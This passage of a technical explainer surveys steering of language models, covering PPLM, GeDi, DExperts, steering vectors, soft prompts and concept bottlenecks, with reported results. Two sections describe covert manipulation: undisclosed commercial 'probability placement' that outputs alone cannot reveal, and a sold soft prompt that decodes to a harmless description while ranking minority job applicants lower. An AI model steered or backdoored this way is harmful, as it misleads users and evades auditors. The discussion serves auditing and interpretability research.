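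Some samples matched the requested sentiment in unexpected ways. When steered towards negative sentiment, the model continued "The chicken" as "The chickenpox epidemic". Given "My dog died" and steered towards positive sentiment, it wrote that the dog was in heaven and described being "so thankful for him".

PPLM's main drawback was speed, because every update needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole language model. Krause and colleagues found that the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 took 0.060 seconds per token without control and 3.116 seconds with PPLM at ten updates per token. At those rates, a 256-token text takes about 15 seconds without steering and more than 13 minutes with it.

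### Changing the probabilities instead

The obvious alternative is to multiply the output probabilities by the classifier's score, without changing the hidden states. When Dathathri and colleagues tried this with their own attribute models, 36% of texts were on topic and 19% had the right sentiment. They concluded that shifting the hidden states was more effective than reweighting the output. Reweighting later worked well in three methods that used better attribute models.

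FUDGE, whose classifier predicts attributes of the finished text, did much better than PPLM on a poetry task. Yang and Klein gave each system the first line of a couplet from a Shakespeare sonnet. The second line had to have ten syllables in the right rhythm, rhyme with the first and end a sentence. FUDGE met all these requirements in 44% of cases, a fine-tuned GPT-2 in 21% and PPLM in none. FUDGE's classifiers take the text itself as input, while PPLM's use hidden states. PPLM's classifiers for rhythm and rhyme were very poor, probably because the last hidden layer doesn't hold that information in a form a small classifier can extract. Steering hidden states with a classifier can only work for attributes the classifier can detect in them.

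GeDi, from Krause and colleagues, solves a different problem. An ordinary classifier would have to score every possible next token separately, which means tens of thousands of runs. GeDi uses a small language model trained with two control codes, one for the attribute and one for its opposite, and runs it once with each code. Each run gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and Bayes' rule turns each pair of probabilities into a classifier score. With equal prior odds, and looking only at the next token, the score is

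p(attribute | token) = p(token | attribute) / [p(token | attribute) + p(token | opposite)]

The comparison also cancels out biases that the two codes share. Suppose the small model, trained on movie reviews, gives "cinematic" a probability of 0.02 under both codes. The word scores 0.5, so GeDi does not favour it. "Delightful", with a probability of 0.03 under the positive code and 0.003 under the negative one, scores 0.91. When a small model trained on movie reviews generated text directly, it turned almost any prompt into a movie review, but when it guided GPT-2, it could make text on other subjects positive or negative. GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token, about 33 times faster than PPLM.

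DExperts replaces the two codes with two small language models. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tuned an "expert" on text with the wanted attribute and an "anti-expert" on text with the unwanted one, and combined them with the main model:

p_new(token) ∝ p(token) · [p_expert(token) / p_anti-expert(token)]^α

DExperts used α = 2 against toxicity, which multiplies a token's weight by 16 if the expert rates it four times as likely as the anti-expert does. The sliders of Zhang and colleagues use the same formula but replace the two small models with a single model, run with and without a phrase. To keep the text fluent, DExperts first discards tokens to which the main model gives very low probability, so the experts cannot make them likely again.

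Liu and colleagues compared the methods on a larger GPT-2. The toxicity column gives the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt was toxic. The sentiment column gives the share of positive continuations after neutral prompts when positive text was requested.

| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity | Positive | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 52.0% | 25.5 | 50.0% | 29.3 |
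| PPLM | 51.8% | 32.6 | 52.7% | 142.1 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 | 86.0% | 58.4 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 32.4 | 94.5% | 45.8 |

PPLM barely changed either attribute in Liu and colleagues' tests, yet its perplexity in the sentiment test was almost five times that of GPT-2. These results are much weaker than those in the original PPLM study, although the two studies used different model sizes, prompts and evaluators. PPLM was also so slow that Liu and colleagues ran it on only a tenth of the prompts.

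Reweighting also needs less access to the model. PPLM needs the weights and hidden states, while DExperts cut the chance of a toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1% in a version of GPT-3 for which OpenAI revealed only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. An expert and anti-expert trained for three minutes on one GPU, using a data sample equivalent to about 650 toxic comments, brought GPT-2's toxicity down to about GeDi's level.

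### From a classifier to a fixed vector

Hidden-state steering became much cheaper once researchers stopped recomputing the gradient. The simplest classifier, a linear one, multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant b. The total is the log-odds of the attribute:

ln [p / (1 − p)] = w · h + b

The gradient of the right-hand side with respect to h is w. It doesn't contain h, so it is the same for every text and every token. Following it means adding the same vector each time:

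h′ = h + αw

For a linear classifier, the gradient of the log-odds with respect to the hidden state it reads is the classifier's weight vector w, which a developer can compute once and store as a steering vector. PPLM instead follows the gradient of log p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the desired attribute. That gradient is (1 − p)w, which has the same direction as w but shrinks as p rises. But PPLM cannot use a stored vector, because its classifier reads the final layer while PPLM changes the keys and values of every layer. The computation in between isn't linear, so the gradient with respect to those keys and values depends on the text.

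A steering vector doesn't need a classifier at all. The most common recipe takes hidden states from texts with the attribute and texts without it, and subtracts the averages:

v = mean(h with attribute) − mean(h without attribute)

The two methods can give different directions. Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, (x, y). Two formal texts have states (1, −1) and (3, 1), and two informal texts have states (−1, −1) and (1, 1). The formal average is (2, 0) and the informal average is (0, 0), so their difference is v = (2, 0). A linear classifier with log-odds x − y − 1 separates the groups, giving +1 to both formal texts and −1 to both informal ones. Its weight vector is w = (1, −1).

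Starting from the informal state (−1, −1), the two vectors have these effects:

| Added | New state | Log-odds | Probability of "formal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, −1) | −1 | 0.27 |
| v | (1, −1) | 1 | 0.73 |
| w | (0, −2) | 1 | 0.73 |
| 3v | (5, −1) | 5 | 0.99 |
| 3w | (2, −4) | 5 | 0.99 |

Adding v leads to the state of a real formal text. Adding w gives the same score but leads to a state that none of the four texts produced. The classifier subtracts y because x and y rise together within each group, so the subtraction cancels variation unrelated to formality. This makes the classifier better at detecting formality, but formal and informal texts have the same average y, so there is no reason to change y when making a text formal.

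At triple strength, both vectors move the state far from all four examples, and the classifier gives it a higher probability of being formal than it gave either formal text. PPLM's safeguards address this problem. Fixed vectors have it too, and their users generally handle it by limiting the strength.

The texts for the averages often come from prompts. To make a vector for an "expert" tone, a developer can run the model with an instruction to answer like an expert and with instructions to use other tones, and record the hidden state at the last token each time. This method, called contrastive activation addition (CAA), uses readable instructions to make a vector that then works without them.

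### Directions that depend on the state

A fixed vector gives every text the same push, whatever its current tone. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, returned to computing gradients during generation, but with a classifier that can bend. Theirs is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units. It reads the hidden state at one layer of the language model and gives a score for each of several attributes. Their method, K-Steering, then computes

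h′ = h − α · ∇L(h), where L = mean(scores to avoid) − mean(scores to raise)

K-Steering's classifier takes its input from the same layer that the method changes, so the gradient only has to pass through the small classifier network, whereas PPLM had to send it back through the language model. One classifier also covers any combination of its attributes, including ones to avoid, while the usual way to combine steering vectors is to average them. With a single step, K-Steering still averages directions, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, but it computes new directions for each hidden state.

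The researchers had GPT-4o mini help create two test sets, one with six conversational tones such as "casual" and "cautious", and one with ten debating styles. They steered three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. To compare the methods fairly, they searched for the largest strength at which GPT-4o mini still rated the output coherent, separately for each method and combination of attributes. A separate classifier on the model's final layer then measured how much the probability of the requested attributes had risen. DCT, another baseline, learns 256 vectors without labels and picks those that best match the request. Averaged over the five combinations of model and test set, the increases were:

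| Attributes requested | CAA | DCT | K-Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Part of the decline from top to bottom occurs because the classifier's probabilities sum to 1, so three requested attributes cannot average more than one third each. Oozeer and colleagues report that K-Steering beat or tied both baselines in every comparison, but CAA did better in their own figures for one of the 15, two tones on Mistral 7B.

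A bigger doubt is that a method that follows one classifier's gradient may do especially well when a similar classifier evaluates it. To check this, the researchers had a language model grade the texts directly, using the attribute combinations on which the classifier had found the largest differences between K-Steering and CAA. The language model and the classifier scored the same method higher in 10 of 15 cases. For three attributes at once, they agreed in only two of five cases, and the language model scored CAA higher in the other three. The evidence for K-Steering is therefore good for single attributes but weak for the combinations it was designed for.

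When the researchers steered all layers at once instead of one, both methods scored close to 0.8 on a scale combining attribute strength and coherence, and neither was clearly better.

K-Steering recomputes the direction after each step, so taking several steps lets it follow a curved path. With small steps, results kept improving up to ten steps, the most tested. The best scores came from two medium-sized steps. With larger steps, the text became incoherent, as in PPLM's potato example six years earlier, and the score fell to zero.

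K-Steering can also remove an attribute in one step, by reversing the part of the hidden state that lies along the gradient g:

h′ = h − 2 · (h · g / g · g) · g

If h is (3, 1) and g points along the first axis, reversing the component of h along g gives (−3, 1), while deleting it gives (0, 1). Reversal worked better than deleting a difference-of-means vector for six of the ten debating styles. For the tones, the simpler deletion method worked better five times and tied once.

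### Detecting an attribute and changing it

In the two-dimensional example, the better detector was not the better steering direction. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) tested whether this happens in real models. The study used ten language models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters and 15 tasks, on subjects including gender, emotion, countries and grammar.

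Each task compares two possible next words in the same context, such as "she" and "he". The researchers built one direction by subtracting the mean hidden state after one word from the mean after the other, as in CAA. They built another from gradients, without an attribute classifier. For each word, they computed how the model's prediction loss would change with the hidden state just before it. They then subtracted one gradient from the other and averaged the differences over many contexts. The result, which they call CAGA, is a fixed vector that developers can reuse, whereas PPLM discards each gradient after one token.

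The researchers scored detection by how well a direction separated the words' classes from each other and from neutral text, and steering by how much it changed the probability of the target word. For each direction, they used the strength that had the largest effect on validation examples while leaving general language modelling almost unharmed. CAA was the best detector overall, while a related method that uses gradients to change the model's weights steered best. CAGA, which changes only hidden states, steered about twice as well as CAA, but this advantage largely disappeared when the researchers applied the methods to all layers instead of choosing the best layer.

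In a smaller comparison they added a logistic probe, which is a linear classifier like the one above. These are the results for Qwen3.5 2B, with detection on a scale to 100 and steering as the average change in probability, in percentage points:

| Direction | Gender: detection | Gender: steering | Country: detection | Country: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | 100.0 | 0.9 | 100.0 | 0.3 |
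| CAA | 100.0 | 2.0 | 100.0 | 8.0 |
| CAGA | 88.7 | 23.4 | 82.0 | 17.4 |

The probe detected both attributes perfectly but usually changed the output very little. There were exceptions on Mistral 7B, where the probe shifted results on the country task by 43.0 points, more than CAA (20.1) or CAGA (33.3), and CAA beat CAGA on gender.

Timing explains only part of the difference. Before the model reads "she" or "he", the context and hidden states are identical, so CAA can only compare states after the word, but steering has to act before it. Gradients are available at the earlier position because they depend on which word the researcher asks about. To test the effect of timing, Drechsel and Herbold also selected sparse autoencoder features at the earlier position. Average steering rose only from 5.0 to 7.5 points, still well below the gradient methods.

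The study measured the probability of a single word and did not generate longer texts. Emotion, the task closest to controlling sentiment, was among the hardest to steer. On Qwen3.5 2B, CAGA moved it by 2.5 points and CAA moved it by 0.8.

### Steering that leaves no trace in the prompt

The operator of a steered model works with readable names, such as "science" or "expert". The name is a fairly loose guide to the effect, which depends on the classifier or word list behind it. For example, PPLM's word list for the topic "space" contains the word "space" itself, and when the model continued "The pizza" on that topic, it described a restaurant with "space for an outdoor space space". An operator can at least read the word list, but can learn very little from a classifier's weights or the numbers in a steering vector.

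Someone reading the output may not know it was steered. A hidden written instruction is text in the model's context, and users sometimes get a chatbot to reveal it. Steering vectors and changes to the output probabilities add no text to the context.

Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, argues that a bias cannot be traced to its source from the output alone. If a chatbot keeps recommending one company's software, the preference might come from training data, fine-tuning, a hidden instruction, retrieved documents or steering. Camargo uses the term "probability placement" for an undisclosed commercial arrangement that makes a sponsor's product more likely to appear, or to appear next to words like "reliable", in what looks like ordinary advice.

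The argument includes a short proof that no one can tell from output alone whether a model is being steered. Let p be the model's next-token probabilities and q any other set of probabilities over tokens the model might produce. An operator can turn p into q by multiplying each token's probability by q/p. If "good", "cold" and "awful" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, multiplying them by 1.6, 0.5 and 0.25 gives 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. Another company could train a model that produces these same probabilities without steering. Because the two systems' output probabilities are identical, collecting more samples would not help anyone tell them apart.

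Camargo says the result extends "conceptually" to hidden-state steering but does not prove it. Part of the extension is easy to prove. Adding a fixed vector is equivalent to changing a bias, so a steered model and a retrained one can produce identical output. But the claim that steering can reach every possible q does not hold for hidden states. A hidden state typically has a few thousand numbers and a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, so changing the final hidden state can produce only some of the possible sets of probabilities.

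Camargo's argument does not rest on measurements, and the probabilities in the product placement example are illustrative. The paper presents no evidence that any major provider secretly steers its models for political or commercial ends. Its closest real precedent is watermarking, in which providers slightly alter token probabilities so that software can later identify the text as machine-written. Watermarking shows that such changes are practical on a large scale, but it does not favour a product or an opinion.

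The proof also assumes that an auditor has only the output. With open weights, an auditor could run the original model and compare the results. Without them, an auditor could still ask a chatbot to compare brand A with brand B, then B with A, and check over many samples whether it favours one regardless of order. This can reveal a bias but not which part of the system causes it. To identify the cause, Camargo proposes that providers run their models on hardware that issues signed records of the exact weights, steering rules and sampling settings in use. These records would prove which rules were running, but an auditor with access to the rules would still have to judge whether they were acceptable.

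## What does a soft prompt do, and can it be read?

A soft prompt is a series of trained vectors that, like a written instruction, steers a frozen model from the start of the input. Like a steering vector, it is a set of numbers with a name attached, and nobody can tell from the numbers whether the name is accurate.

### Prompt tuning and prefix tuning

A written prompt of 20 tokens reaches the model as 20 embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens in the first layer. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, who introduced prompt tuning in 2021, trained such vectors directly. The method has four steps:

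1. Place some vectors, say 20, in front of the input's embeddings. They often start as copies of the embeddings of common words.
2. Run the frozen model on the whole sequence and compute the loss on the desired output.
3. Work backwards to find how each number in the 20 vectors affects the loss, and adjust the vectors to reduce it.
4. Repeat over the training examples, then store the vectors and place them before every new input.

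Prompt tuning uses the same loss as conditional training, but replaces the fixed label with vectors. It trains these vectors until the model responds to them, instead of changing the model itself.

In a model whose embeddings have 4,096 numbers each, a soft prompt of 20 vectors contains 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 trained values. If the model has 8 billion weights, that is about 0.001% of the number that full fine-tuning would adjust. One copy of the model can serve many tasks, each with its own small file of vectors.

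Prompt tuning sets only the vectors that enter the first layer, and the model computes the vectors at those positions in later layers. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, trained vectors for every layer instead, and found that performance dropped significantly when they trained only the embeddings. With 32 layers, 20 vectors per layer make about 2.6 million values, or twice that if the developer trains full-width keys and values separately. Every written prompt has an equivalent soft prompt, and every soft prompt has an equivalent prefix, but neither is true in reverse.

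Lengthening the prefix helped up to 200 positions for summarizing and 10 for turning tables into text. When training data was scarce, starting the prefix from the activations of real words worked much better than starting it from random numbers. Developers often have a small network generate the prefix during training instead of adjusting its keys and values independently. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Prefix-tuning*, showed that this ties the keys to the values, and that the shared structure lets the prefix learn from fewer examples.

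### Prefixes for attributes

The simplest way to control an attribute is to train one prefix on positive reviews and another on negative ones. But a prefix trained on positive film reviews learns to produce film reviews as well as positive text. Contrastive prefixes, which Qian and colleagues introduced in 2022, reduce this problem by training the prefixes together. Besides the usual loss, each positive text x contributes a term that rewards a high value of

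p(x | positive prefix) / [p(x | positive prefix) + p(x | negative prefix)]

Anything that both prefixes make equally likely, such as the word "film", cancels out. GeDi compares two control codes in the same way while generating text, whereas contrastive prefixes are compared only during training.

Tailor, another method from 2022, combines attributes by placing separately trained soft prompts one after another, for example one for positive sentiment and one for Mexican food. Simply joining them makes the text less fluent and sensitive to the order of the prompts, because each prompt was trained alone at the start of the input. Tailor therefore stops the prompts from attending to each other and renumbers their positions. It can also add a small trained connector between them.

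Both methods learn from texts that have the attribute. Ajwani, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Plug and Play with Prompts*, used a classifier instead. Their method, PPP, needs only the openings of texts to train the prompt. With the soft prompt placed before each opening, GPT-2 Large generates a continuation. A smaller GPT-2 trained as a classifier scores the result, and the gradient of that score updates the prompt. Like PPLM, PPP replaces each discrete choice of token with a weighted average of token vectors, but it gives the most likely token nearly all the weight.

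PPLM computes similar gradients for every token it generates, but PPP needs them only in training. Ajwani and colleagues found that training soon produced prompts that led to incoherent text with good scores. They added a second loss, which grows as the prompt moves the next-token probabilities further from what they would be without it.

They trained each prompt on 480 openings written by GPT-4 and tested it on 64 others. A separate classifier judged whether the text had the requested sentiment. These are the results for classifiers trained on film reviews (SST-5) and business reviews (Yelp), including the two versions of PPP that worked best:

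| Method | SST-5 accuracy | Perplexity | Yelp accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 42.7% | 12.7 | 54.2% | 11.9 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 52.1% | 31.6 | 70.8% | 32.7 |
| PPLM | 58.3% | 39.9 | 56.7% | 49.2 |
| GeDi | 70.3% | 127.3 | 60.4% | 82.4 |
| PPP, second-best version | 61.5% | 25.0 | 57.3% | 20.6 |
| PPP, best version | 92.7% | 24.6 | 91.7% | 20.4 |

The best version performs far better than the rest, but the second-best had lower accuracy than GeDi on both datasets, although its text was much more predictable. The written instruction was also a weak baseline, because GPT-2 was not trained to follow instructions.

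### What a prefix changes inside an attention head

An attention head is one of several parallel units in an attention layer. At position i, it compares a query vector qᵢ with the key kⱼ of each available token, and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to 1:

eᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d), Aᵢⱼ = eᵢⱼ / Σᵣ eᵢᵣ

where d is the length of the key vectors. The head's output is the weighted average of the tokens' values, tᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ.

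Now add one prefix vector with key k₀ and value v₀. It adds a term eᵢ₀ to the denominator and takes a share of the attention:

αᵢ = eᵢ₀ / (eᵢ₀ + Σᵣ eᵢᵣ)

The numerators for the original tokens don't change, so each of their weights shrinks by the same factor, from Aᵢⱼ to (1 − αᵢ)Aᵢⱼ. The new output is

tᵢ′ = αᵢ v₀ + (1 − αᵢ) tᵢ

Suppose a head at the word "was" in "The soup was" has these scores, and the prefix scores 10:

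| Position | Score e | Weight without prefix | Weight with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 10 | – | 0.50 |
| The | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| soup | 6 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| was | 3 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

"Soup" gets twice as much attention as "was" in both cases, and no choice of prefix can change that ratio in this layer. The prefix can only pull the output towards its own value, v₀. This resembles adding a steering vector, except that the strength of the pull depends on how much attention the current text gives the prefix.

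Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) derived this result in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* and confirmed it in the first layer of LLaMA. A longer prefix contributes several values, so in principle it could push different texts in different directions. In the prefixes they examined, though, the distribution of attention across the prefix positions barely changed with the input.

The restriction applies to a single layer with a given input. That layer's altered output goes to the next layer, where it can change which tokens get attention. In a simplified two-layer model, Petrov and colleagues found that a prefix can make some tokens draw more attention overall. Fine-tuning can also change which tokens attend to which others.

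### Selecting skills and learning new ones

Petrov and colleagues tested whether a prefix can teach a transformer a new task, using tiny models trained on lists of digits. One model, with a single attention head, had learned to sort in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but a prefix of one vector scored 0%. To sort in descending order, the head has to attend to the largest numbers first, and a prefix can't reorder its attention that way.

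A second model had learned four tasks: sorting numbers in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each, and adding two to each. Nothing in the input indicated which task to perform, but a prefix made the model perform the right one with at least 90% accuracy. In a deeper model, a prefix produced a new combination, sorting the list and adding one to each number, with 93% accuracy. But a prefix reached only 1% accuracy on replacing each number with how often it occurs, although two layers are enough for that task and the model had 40.

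Petrov and colleagues concluded that prompts and prefixes can call up and combine skills from pretraining but cannot teach a skill that needs new patterns of attention. This is a mild restriction for most attributes, because the pretraining data for any large model includes plenty of formal, cheerful and simple text, so the prefix only has to select a style the model has already learned.

In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) proved that a single transformer can approximate any function in a very broad class if it is given the right soft prompt. For the proof, they constructed a special transformer that contains a huge collection of functions, from which the prompt selects one. They also constructed simple datasets that no soft prompt, however long, can make an ordinary single-layer transformer memorize. The two kinds of result are compatible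 because what a prompt can do depends on what the frozen model already contains.

Soft prompts can produce outputs that single tokens don't. Petrov and colleagues tried each of LLaMA 7B's 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt and got 24,426 different continuations. By varying a single trained vector instead, they got 46,812 different ten-token continuations and had not found them all.

### Prompts as evidence

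Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, use Bayes' rule to explain how a prompt selects among a model's skills. Just as a model trained on Wikipedia and Reddit infers which source a text comes from, a model trained on many tasks infers the likely task from the text so far and predicts accordingly. A prompt supplies evidence for one task. In the ideal case, a long enough written prompt can make the model predict as well as possible on any single task from its pretraining. A written prompt may fall short when the target is a mixture of tasks or something substantially new.

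The researchers tested this by training small networks on sequences of flips from coins with every possible bias, then looking for a six-position prefix that would prepare a network for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. An ideal predictor with this training estimates the chance of heads as (heads + 1) / (flips + 2). After one head in six flips, the estimate is 2/8 = 0.25, and after no heads it is 1/8 = 0.125. No sequence of six flips gives exactly 0.2, and because six flips are weak evidence, the estimate will keep changing as new flips arrive.

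A soft prompt of the same length avoided the problem. Its vectors matched no real flip and gave the network more information than any six flips could. Genewein and colleagues checked every sequence of real tokens, and none worked as well. Soft prompts even made untrained transformers predict coin flips well, which is hard to explain if soft prompts only select skills learned in pretraining. But when the target was an equal mixture of coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, even soft prompts could not fully adapt the network, although changing its weights could.

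### The limits of written prompts

Written prompts have further limits because they must use tokens from the vocabulary. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the best prompt of reasonable length is NP-hard, which means that no known efficient method works in every case. It also proves that for some sets of questions, written prompts of polynomial length cannot steer any transformer to every possible set of answers. This second result does not contradict the universality proofs, which use soft prompts or specially built transformers.

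A soft prompt can be too short or too long relative to the answer. If the answer is much longer than the prompt, the prompt's influence fades and the average loss per token ends up nearly the same as without it. If the prompt is much longer than the answer, the model gives nearly the same answer to any two questions of equal length that end in the same token. A prompt whose length grows in proportion to the answer can avoid both problems, at least for some transformers. These theorems prove that such thresholds exist for each model but don't give their values, which may be far beyond the lengths people use.

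The same caution applies to the paper's result on how many examples a prompt needs. For a prompt of at most L tokens, a vocabulary of T tokens and N test examples, the success rate on those examples differs from the true rate by at most

[√(8L ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 ln(1/δ))] / √N

with probability 1 − δ. For 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 176,000 examples. The formula has to cover every prompt of that length, including one chosen because it happened to do well on the examples. A person who writes one instruction before seeing any examples needs far fewer to check it.

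### Decoding vectors into the nearest words

Since soft prompts have the same format as token embeddings, the obvious way to read one is to replace each vector with the token whose embedding is closest. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that the resulting text can be completely misleading. They trained soft prompts for five classification tasks while also pulling the vectors towards the embeddings of an unrelated text:

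loss = task loss + γ · distance from the chosen text

They used 62 such texts: 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences from a large collection. Even with γ as small as 0.01, the prompts usually decoded to almost exactly the chosen text and still worked for their original task. Overlap below is an F1 score for the words that the decoded and chosen texts share, where 100 is a perfect match.

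| Task | Accuracy, ordinary soft prompt | Accuracy, decodes to unrelated text | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, 5 classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2 |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9 |
| Type of answer | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1 |

One soft prompt used to rate film reviews decoded to a line of code for limiting a number to a range. Another, used to sort news articles by topic, decoded to an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Prompts that decoded to a correct description of their task worked no better than those that decoded to irrelevant text.

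A soft prompt can decode to unrelated text and still work because each token is the nearest one to infinitely many vectors. Those vectors all decode to the same token but can have very different effects after passing through many layers. When the prompt had to decode to unrelated text, the largest GPT-2 lost 0.2% of its accuracy at sorting film reviews into two classes, compared with 1.2% for the smallest.

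Khashabi and colleagues describe how someone could exploit this. A company might sell a soft prompt for ranking job applications. The prompt could decode to a harmless description but make the model rank applicants from a minority group lower. A customer who tested it on a few applications might never notice the bias.

### Rewarding prompts for being readable

*Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two requirements for a decoded prompt. It is faithful if its words capture what the vectors do, and scrutable if a person can understand the words. One can test faithfulness by using the words as a prompt and comparing the results with those of the soft prompt. A soft prompt that decodes to another task's instructions, as some of Khashabi and colleagues' do, is scrutable but not faithful.

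Patel and colleagues used low perplexity under a larger GPT-2 as their measure of scrutability, and added it to the reward in RLPrompt, a method that searches for prompts by trial and error. RLPrompt produces ordinary tokens, so nothing gets lost in decoding and its prompts are faithful automatically. The researchers tested it on sentiment classification with DistilGPT2, a very small model:

| Reward | Accuracy, 5 tokens | Sample prompt |
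|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 81% | Role Owner Media Widget profoundly |
| Accuracy and readability | 71% | Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely |
| Readability only | 50% | Site Style Set Style : |

With 15 tokens, accuracy fell from 78% to 69%. Patel and colleagues see a fundamental trade-off between readability and performance, but they tested discrete prompts on small models, and even the "readable" prompts make no sense. The experiment mainly shows that perplexity is a poor measure of whether a person can understand a prompt. Repetition lowers perplexity here too, and one of the 15-token prompts contained "Manager" seven times.

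They also tried PEZ, which trains continuous vectors but computes each gradient at the nearest real tokens. On yes-or-no questions, PEZ scored 38%, the same as using no prompt, while an ordinary soft prompt scored 62%. They therefore didn't test PEZ with a readability reward.

### Having the model describe the prompt

A soft prompt may have a meaning as a whole even if its individual vectors match no words. In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) used the model itself to describe that meaning. Their method, InSPEcT, runs the model on the soft prompt and copies the hidden states from one layer. It then runs the model on a text that lists several task descriptions and ends in a row of placeholders, replacing the placeholders' hidden states with the copied ones. The model continues the list with a description of the soft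 prompt's task.

On Llama 2 7B, a soft prompt for film reviews yielded the description "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". The best descriptions named every class and scored 0.8 to 0.9 for word overlap (ROUGE-1) with descriptions the researchers wrote. Descriptions were often unclear early in training, and improved as the soft prompts became more accurate and longer. The researchers left one of their five tasks out of the results because both its accuracy and its descriptions were poor.

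InSPEcT could also reveal shortcuts that the developer had not meant the prompt to learn. Ramati and colleagues trained prompts on SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, which has known shortcuts such as words that occur unusually often with one answer. When the researchers had the model list the features it used for each answer, these words appeared more often than before training. The model also tended to give the associated answer too often when a description contained one of these words, but on average had no such bias when the word was absent. This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't test whether editing the descriptions changed the model's behaviour.

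### Training a translator

InSPEcT works only with the right pair of layers, one to copy from and one to copy to. Finding that pair in a 32-layer model means searching 1,024 combinations, most of which produce nonsense. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained dedicated translators instead. They trained a 20-vector soft prompt for Llama 3.1 8B on each of thousands of small tasks, then fine-tuned copies of the same model to turn the vectors into words. They trained one copy on 5,500 synthetic classification tasks to list the class labels, and another on 539 varied tasks, such as summarizing and question writing, to write out the instructions.

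On new classification tasks, the first translator named 80% of the correct labels, while InSPEcT named none. The second translator's task was harder, and its descriptions scored 0.238 for overlap with the true instructions, compared with 0.143 for InSPEcT. When given prompts for sorting film reviews into five classes, it described sorting messages into invitations, calls to retweet and general information.

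Kongsomjit and colleagues tested whether the descriptions were more than plausible guesses by using them as written prompts. They generated ten for each task, kept the one that worked best on training examples and tested it on new ones. The outputs had an average overlap of 0.22 with the correct answers, which is about 32% of the soft prompts' score of roughly 0.7, compared with 13% for InSPEcT's descriptions. About 84% of Kongsomjit and colleagues' descriptions did at least as well as a generic prompt with no information about the task, and they also worked on GPT-4o mini, a model from another company.

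The 32% understates how well the translator works, because even the tasks' original instructions did not score much higher. Most of the gap therefore comes from using any description of the task in place of the soft prompt. The soft prompt had learned from hundreds of examples and presumably picked up details, such as the exact form of the answers, that a general description leaves out.

An auditor would also need those details. Kongsomjit and colleagues point out that their translator learned to describe what a task is but not how the prompt solves it, because its training texts never covered that. It would probably describe the prompt that marks down minority applicants as ranking job applications. Neither study tested whether a description can show how strongly a prompt pushes text towards an attribute such as formality.

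## Can readable concepts be built into a model's hidden states?

Interpreting a model's vectors after training is unreliable, so some developers decide in advance what certain units inside the model will represent. The usual design is a concept bottleneck, a layer in which each unit represents a named concept, such as "positive sentiment" or "sport". A person can read a unit's value to see whether the model has detected that concept, and can change the value to steer the output.

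### How a concept bottleneck works

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottlenecks for image classification in 2020. In a language model, the bottleneck usually sits between the last hidden state and the scores for the next token. A small network converts the hidden state into one number per concept, and a table of weights converts those numbers into token scores. This last step is linear, so each concept adds a definite amount to each token's score.

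Suppose the text so far is "The soup was" and the bottleneck has a unit for positive sentiment. Each word's score is the unit's value times the word's weight, plus whatever the rest of the model contributes. Softmax then gives these probabilities:

| Next word | Weight from the unit | Score from everything else | Probability, unit at 0 | Unit at 0.5 | Unit at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
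| cold | 0 | 1.0 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| awful | −2 | 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.10 | <0.01 |

If the model sets the unit to 0.5, a user who wants a cheerful review can change it to 2. Researchers call this change an intervention.

Training combines two losses:

loss = −Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) − λ · ln p(correct concept | text)

The first term is the usual language loss. The second is the concept loss, which ties each unit to its name and requires text labelled with concepts. The weight λ sets how much the concept loss counts.

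A short list of concepts can't predict text on its own. Four news topics, for example, contain no information about grammar. So designers add a second channel of unnamed units, which learn whatever the named concepts don't cover. In the table, this channel is part of "everything else".

The second channel can also learn sentiment, which lets the model bypass the sentiment unit. If the channel added another 8 to the score of "awful", that word would remain the most likely even with the sentiment unit at 2. The unit would still detect sentiment correctly, but setting it would have little effect on the generated text.

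### Keeping concepts out of the second channel

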